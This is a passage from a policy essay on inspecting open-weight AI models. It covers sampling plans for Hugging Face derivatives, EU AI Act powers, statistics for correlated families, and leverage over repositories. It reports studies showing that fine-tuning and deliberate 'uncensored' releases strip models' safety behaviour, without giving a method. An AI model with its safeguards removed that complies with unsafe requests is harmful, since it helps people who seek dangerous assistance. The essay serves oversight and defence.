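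An honest record may also fail to match the inspector's run exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow over many steps. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh published a partial solution, in which the original run records certain rounding decisions and the inspector's run follows them. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but the larger of their two models had 117 million parameters, and frontier models are thousands of times bigger.

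Inspectors could also use the snapshots to look for secret training runs. If an undeclared run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, and each of those chips kept a snapshot from it, a random check of 299 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. This works only if the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips. Shavit's plan therefore calls for governments to track specialised chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

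## A sampling inspection for open-weight models and their derivatives

Evaluators can work inside OpenAI or Anthropic only by invitation, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The maker gets no notice and has no say in what the tester examines. However, the tester may not be able to see the training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 but 39 per cent in 2025. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a deployed AI system's behaviour also depends on the software, data and users around the model, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

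A bigger obstacle is the number of models, because anyone can also alter an open-weight model and publish the result.

### Millions of models, few ancestors

In late October 2026, the *Models* page of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, listed 3,192,960 public models. The total grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. That is roughly 2,500 new models a day.

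A large share of these models descend from a few families. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. The Qwen count had passed 170,000 by the start of December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

The totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported 113,000 derivatives by its usual count and over 200,000 if it included every model with Qwen in its tags. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, and left out repackaged copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. By that count, Qwen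 was the parent of 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, and Meta's Llama of 11 per cent.

Downloads are even more concentrated. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 accounted for half of all downloads. A year later, theCUBE Research reported that about 44,000 models, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that 45 per cent of models had at least 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research puts the share at 14 per cent. New uploads can explain only part of that gap, so the two must have counted downloads differently. By either count, an inspector who tested a few thousand well-chosen models would cover a large share of downloads.

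Choosing models to inspect by downloads alone would be a mistake. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that one model accounted for 9 per cent of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models in July 2026. That model converts sentences into numbers so that software can search them, and it cannot write instructions for anything. Inspectors would first have to separate models that generate text, images or code from those that only sort or search.

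### What a repository cannot show

Hugging Face identifies a model's parent mainly from a tag added by the person who uploaded the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. But if the uploader leaves the tag blank, a derivative looks like an original model.

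Written documentation does little to fill the gaps. About a third of the models had no model card, the page that describes a model's purpose and limits, and most of those had no declared relatives either. The child's card was about half as long as the parent's on average when both had one, and roughly 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contained wording typical of automatically generated text. The licence had changed in 15 per cent of parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. A safety rule that relied on each maker to pass conditions on to the next would probably weaken in the same way.

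Anyone who downloads a model can alter it and never publish the result. No list includes these private copies, so inspectors cannot select them at any sampling rate. Other derivatives are published on other repositories, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and serve it from its own machines, so a model with a million users may show a single download. Automated software can inflate the count. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program for running models that repeatedly downloads a small, outdated model for routine tests. To reduce this distortion, they counted one download per user per day and, for some analyses, ignored models more than a year old. A regulator would do better with figures from hosting firms, which know how much text each model processes.

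Hugging Face reports that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Inspectors who sampled once a year would often test models that people had already stopped using.

### What tests of altered models have found

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new examples, can weaken its safety behaviour even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that chat models from Meta and OpenAI answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data.

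*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports similar results for open models and for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini still refused more often than the open models did, but some of its answers were threatening or sexually offensive, which the researchers had not seen from the original. A test that only counts refusals would miss that change. Harmfulness also varied among five derivatives of the same parent model that were fine-tuned in much the same way.

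Some makers remove safeguards on purpose. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Bahrad Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety behaviour and tested 20 representative ones. On average, they complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models. The sample included only models with modified safety behaviour, so the result is not an estimate for derivatives in general. Two models that their makers called "uncensored" were on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, with about two million downloads each.

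A derivative can also inherit a weakness from its parent model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one official release from the French company Mistral complied with about 70 per cent of the harmful requests in a benchmark before anyone had altered it. If a derivative of that model failed a safety test, the person who fine-tuned it might not have caused the failure. Inspectors would have to run the same test on the parent to find out.

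Both the base model and the alteration therefore matter, but these studies cannot show which matters more among public derivatives. Most tested models that the researchers had altered themselves, and Sokhansanj looked for models with modified safeguards. Researchers would have to draw derivatives at random from a repository and test each alongside its parent to estimate what share fail and to separate inherited faults from new ones.

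They would also have to trust the grading. With hundreds of models to test, software has to judge most of the answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used a judging model that had scored 0.81 for agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but a judge that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe answers would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail 50 questions in 1,000. Safety tests should also take account of a model's capability, as the paper's title says, because a model damaged by bad training may respond to a dangerous request with nonsense, which is harmless but little evidence that its safeguards work.

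### What European law covers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, the products built with models (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*). A derivative posted on Hugging Face is usually just a model, so the national authorities may have no role until someone builds it into a product.

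Few people who alter a general-purpose model take on its provider's duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, they generally do so only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, or 100,000 times the 10¹⁹ that a hobbyist's fine-tuning might take. Companies that cross the threshold are responsible only for their own changes. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computing power rather than danger, and a small alteration can remove a model's safeguards.

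The rules for systems are stricter. The Act lists some uses as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts another system to a high-risk use. Providers of most systems for the listed uses must register them in an EU database. The database gives inspectors a sampling frame, which New York City lacks, for products such as hiring tools, but it does not list open-weight models or their derivatives. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

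The EU AI Act's *Article 74* lets market surveillance authorities demand full access to the documentation that providers of these systems hold and to their training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities' task requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether a high-risk system complies and if tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article also lets them use two powers from general product law remotely. They can inspect without notice, and they can obtain samples of a product, under a false identity if necessary, and take them apart. An inspector could therefore pose as a customer and test the version that customers get.

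Many countries have been slow to appoint authorities to use these powers. The deadline was August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's list showed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments still awaited final adoption. The list may understate progress, because a country can appoint an authority before its contact point is listed. New York's experience suggests that complaints, which the Commission calls an "essential contribution" to enforcement, will not be enough.

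### An illustrative plan

The following plan shows how an authority could divide a fixed budget among open-weight models. All the population figures and costs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow. The plan assumes that about a million models remain after inspectors remove duplicates and models that do not generate anything.

A standard test puts a few hundred new questions to a model. Software grades the answers, and people check some of them. If this takes one person a day, a team of ten can do about 2,000 tests a year. An in-depth test of a base model takes as much work as ten standard tests.

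| Group | Assumed number | How inspectors choose | Tests a year | Cost in standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used base models | 100 | All of them | 100 in-depth | 1,000 |
| Popular derivatives | 20,000 | In proportion to recent use | 500 standard | 500 |
| All other models | 980,000 | At random | 300 standard | 300 |
| Base models after major updates | As they occur | All, until the money runs out | 200 standard | 200 |

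Base models take half the budget because a fault in one can spread to thousands of derivatives. The in-depth test should measure what a model can do without its safeguards, since somebody is likely to publish a version without them soon. A version of a new DeepSeek model with its refusals removed was on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, less than two weeks after the date in the original model's name. If a base model could give serious help with a biological weapon, inspectors need to know before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

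For popular derivatives, the authority would sample downloads as financial auditors sample dollars. Suppose the 20,000 derivatives receive 500 million downloads a year. With 500 selections, a derivative with 100,000 downloads would have a one in ten chance of being tested. If the tests never missed a fault and all 500 came back clean, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that failing models accounted for less than about 0.6 per cent of downloads in the group. It should spread the selections over ten draws of 50, one about every five weeks, because interest in a model fades quickly.

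This method is also hard to evade. If the authority tested every derivative with more than 50,000 downloads, a maker could avoid inspection by posting ten identical copies with 10,000 downloads each. Under proportional sampling, the ten copies together have the same chance of selection as one derivative with 100,000 downloads.

The 300 random tests are mainly for measuring the failure rate. If all 300 models pass, the rate among the other 980,000 is probably below 1 per cent, which still allows up to 9,800 failures. Each of these models has a 0.03 per cent chance of being inspected, far too low to deter anyone. If ten of them were dangerous enough to cause a disaster, the sample would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. But the random sample can show whether the authority is right to concentrate on popular models. If 10 per cent of obscure models failed but only 1 per cent of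 popular ones, the authority might want to find out who was using the obscure ones.

The budget for updates covers two retests per base model each year. If a retest gave a clearly different result from the last one, inspectors would repeat the in-depth test. They would have to record the exact version of the files they examined, because a maker can replace the files the next day under the same name. An updated derivative would go back into the next draw.

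The plan can handle a growing number of derivatives, since 300 random tests would measure the last group's failure rate just as precisely if the group doubled in size. New base models add much more work, because each widely used one requires an in-depth test and two retests, which together take as much work as 12 standard tests. Under these assumptions, an authority short of inspectors would benefit more from having fewer base models than from having fewer derivatives.

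### What shared ancestry does to the sample

The rule of three assumes that each test provides separate information. Derivatives of the same base model share most of what they learned, so a second test in the same family is partly a repeat of the first. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if relatives fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. If inspectors test n derivatives, with m from each family, the sample is worth about as much as this many independent tests:

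n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose inspectors test 300 derivatives from 10 families, 30 in each, and the correlation is 0.3. The sample is equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 31, independent tests. If all 300 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10 per cent. Inspectors who ignored the correlation would report 1 per cent. The table compares other ways to divide the tests at the same correlation.

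| Families | Derivatives tested in each | Total tests | Equivalent independent tests | Limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 31 | 10% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 33 | 9% |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 231 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |

Testing ten times as many derivatives from the same ten families barely lowers the limit, while spreading 300 tests over 50 families cuts it to a quarter.

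The correction applies when inspectors draw conclusions about families they did not test, including future ones. The 300 random tests in the plan do not need it, as long as the authority uses them only to describe the models on its list that year. A random draw from the whole list samples large and small families in proportion to their size, so the 1 per cent limit still holds. But if most of those 300 models descended from Qwen, the result would be weak evidence about the derivatives of a new base model released the next month.

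Nobody has measured the correlation for safety failures, so 0.3 is only an assumption. The correlation probably differs between faults. A gap in the base model's original safety training may affect nearly all its derivatives, while damage from careless fine-tuning would affect only some. An authority could estimate the correlation by testing at least two derivatives in each of many families.

Shared ancestry also has an advantage, because one failure is a warning about its relatives. Suppose 1 per cent of all derivatives fail. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that a derivative fails when another from the same family has failed is

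0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 31 per cent

Inspectors who find a failure in one model should therefore test that model's closest relatives next. If they find the fault in the base model, they can warn the makers of all its declared descendants at once. For IBM's Granite model, one test could lead to warnings about 146 others. If the fault first appeared in a second-generation derivative, inspectors would need to warn only the makers of that derivative's descendants.

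A clean result for the base model, such as a completed filing in China, is much less informative about altered versions, because fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour. Laufer and colleagues also found that derivatives of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. They compared descriptions such as licences and languages, not safety. If safety follows the same pattern, inspectors would learn more about a derivative's behaviour by testing another derivative of the same parent than by testing the parent.

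### When nobody can fine the maker

A failed test deters other developers only if someone can penalise the developer whose model failed. According to Hugging Face, models by individuals and by groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads. Many of these developers use pseudonyms, and a regulator may not know which country they live in.

Inspection does little to deter an anonymous maker, even if every popular derivative is tested. Suppose inspectors detect 80 per cent of failures but have only a 5 per cent chance of identifying the maker and collecting a fine. The maker of a failing derivative then has a 4 per cent chance of paying, so the fine must exceed 25 times the gain to deter them. Many makers earn nothing from a derivative and could not pay a large fine.

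The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts most providers of free, open-source models. Regulators have other leverage over a large company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world, but very little over a hobbyist abroad.

Repositories and hosting firms are easier to reach, since they have addresses, staff and revenue. A repository could require uploaders to name a model's parent, and check this by comparing the two models' parameters. It could ask for proof of identity once a derivative passed, say, 100,000 downloads, which would exempt most hobbyists. When a model failed a test, the repository could put a warning on the model's page and on its descendants' pages. If the fault was serious, it could hide the model from search or remove it.

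Removing a model from a repository doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can post it again under a new name. A repository can recognise an identical file automatically, but a slightly altered one is harder to recognise. If one repository became much stricter than the rest, makers could move to another, and inspectors would lose track of their models. Some people, such as researchers who test safety filters, also have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. For less serious failures, a warning or an age check may therefore do more good than removal.

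Hosting firms run models for customers on the host's computers, so they can stop a model's use there as well as its distribution. A host could refuse to run versions that had failed a serious test. It could also report how much each of the other versions was used, which would improve the sampling. These measures would miss people who run models at home. They would also be intrusive if the host had to inspect customers' private models, though checking whether a file matches one on a list of failed versions reveals much less than reading what customers do with the model.

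Relying on repositories gives them a lot of power, and the largest, Hugging Face, may soon have a new owner. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced in September that the chip company Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion and would keep it open to every model builder. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia also publishes its own models, more than 200 in 2026. If Hugging Face tested models and decided which ones to hide, it would be judging its owner's products alongside those of competitors. An outside body could limit that conflict by keeping its own copy of the list of models and repeating a random share of the tests, much as the engineering colleges did with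 auditors' readings in Gujarat.
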